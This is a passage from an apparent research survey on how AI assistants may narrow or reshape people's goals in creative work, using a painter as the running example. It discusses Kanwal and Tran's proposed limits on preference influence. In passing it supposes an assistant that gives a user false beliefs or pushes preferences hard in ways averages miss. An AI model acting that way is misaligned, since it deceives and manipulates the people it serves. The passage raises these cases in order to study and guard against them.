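Varied examples should help, but real variety may be hard to supply. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites evidence that collections of AI-written texts introduce new content more slowly than human collections, even when researchers adjust the prompts to encourage variety. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who write with AI converge in style even when their models come from different companies. Asking three chatbots for ideas may therefore provide less variety than it seems to. *FocusGen* (2026) instead simulates an audience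 of different characters, whose reactions may contradict the designer's first idea. More voices can also be distracting, a drawback that *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) raises in comparing one general assistant with two specialised ones.

Human examples cause fixation too. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes design contests in which average quality was higher, but originality substantially lower, when people could see the leading entries. Showing a painter good examples may involve the same tradeoff.

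### Asking before narrowing

The assistant can ask the painter whether to keep the boats. Ellis and colleagues note that questions interrupt people and can become a burden, which an open-universe assistance game can take into account. Like thinking aloud, answering a question can also change the work. A painter who has only begun to like the fog may commit to it or give it up when asked.

It is most useful for the assistant to ask the painter a question just before a step that would be hard to undo and that the answer could change. The assistant can mix another grey without asking because that is easy to reverse, but painting over the last boat is hard to reverse. A reasonable default is therefore to help with the current goal in small, reversible steps and to ask before a step that would destroy the alternative. This gives the current goal priority without assuming that it will last, although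 frequent small steps can together still have a large influence.

### Judging how the goal formed

Kanwal and Tran propose judging the process as well as the result. In their approach, Constructive Alignment, an assistant tries to improve a person's wellbeing but has to respect limits on how it affects what they want. They suggest five:

- The assistant should not set a person's immediate wants against their deeper commitments, for example by tempting someone who wants to learn oil painting to let software finish the picture.
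- The person should still endorse what happened when they look back on it.
- The assistant should not change the person's preferences too much or too quickly.
- It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate, for example by telling the painter that the grey wash will never come off when it would.
- The less certain the assistant is about what the person wants, the more it should protect their options.

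These limits cover facts that the rewards in Bob's and Diana's cases leave out. An assistant that gives Bob false beliefs breaks the fourth limit, whatever he later says about it. One limit can also make up for a weakness in another. A person's judgment looking back has the same weakness as the final reward, since the assistant may have influenced that person, but a limit on influence makes this harder to exploit.

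Kanwal and Tran express the limit on influence as

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le \delta_{\max}, \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B$$

Here $\pi$ is the assistant's policy and $\pi_0$ is a baseline policy. $\Delta_t$ is the distance $d$ between the person's expected preferences under the two policies at time $t$. $\Delta_t$ must never exceed $\delta_{\max}$, and its total over time must stay within a budget $B$.

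The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the painter's interest in sunsets, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be 0.1 if they worked alone, 0.5 with a human teacher and 0.7 with the assistant. If the limit at each step is 0.3, the assistant passes when the baseline is the teacher, a difference of 0.2, but fails when the baseline is no help, a difference of 0.6. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline for education, but they leave open the general choice of baseline, the limits and the measure of distance.

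Comparing averages can also miss strong influence on the painter. An assistant that pushed hard towards sunsets or hard away from them, at random, could leave the expected preference unchanged and pass the test. No experiments have tested the proposal yet, so it is more useful as a list of what to check than as a method for an assistant to follow.

### When people want help to settle

People often don't want to keep exploring, though much of the worry about narrowing assumes that they do. *IdeaBlocks* (2025) describes a tool that led people to explore a wider range of graphic designs. One participant liked its broad suggestions when they had no clear idea, but found it hard to get the exact image they wanted once they had "a specific vision". People using the comparison tool explored less, perhaps because they reached a satisfactory design sooner and stopped. A participant in *Exploration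 vs. Fixation* (2025) preferred a tool that made them explore before it produced an image, except when they already had a very specific idea. An assistant that kept offering alternatives to someone with such an idea would get in their way.

*A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) concludes that people doing creative writing prefer AI that inspires them over AI that dominates the process. The evidence for this is weak, because the review infers the preference from which tasks let people contribute ideas. In 46 of its 61 studies, the language model produced all the ideas, so those studies can reveal little about the goals people form through their own efforts.

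Help can also be meant to influence the person receiving it. Carroll and colleagues give educational assistants and therapy chatbots as examples, and Callard's music student enrols in the class to care about something new. A painting teacher who says "leave the boats out" narrows the picture, but the student may have come for that kind of advice. Such advice is easier to accept because the student asked for it, knows it is advice and can ignore it. An assistant could meet the same conditions by saying when it is suggesting a new direction and keeping a copy of the old one.

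One remaining difference is that a teacher who favours fog affects one class, while a popular assistant with the same tendency would affect everyone who uses it. Each painter might be pleased with the result, so researchers would have to compare many people's paintings to notice the effect.
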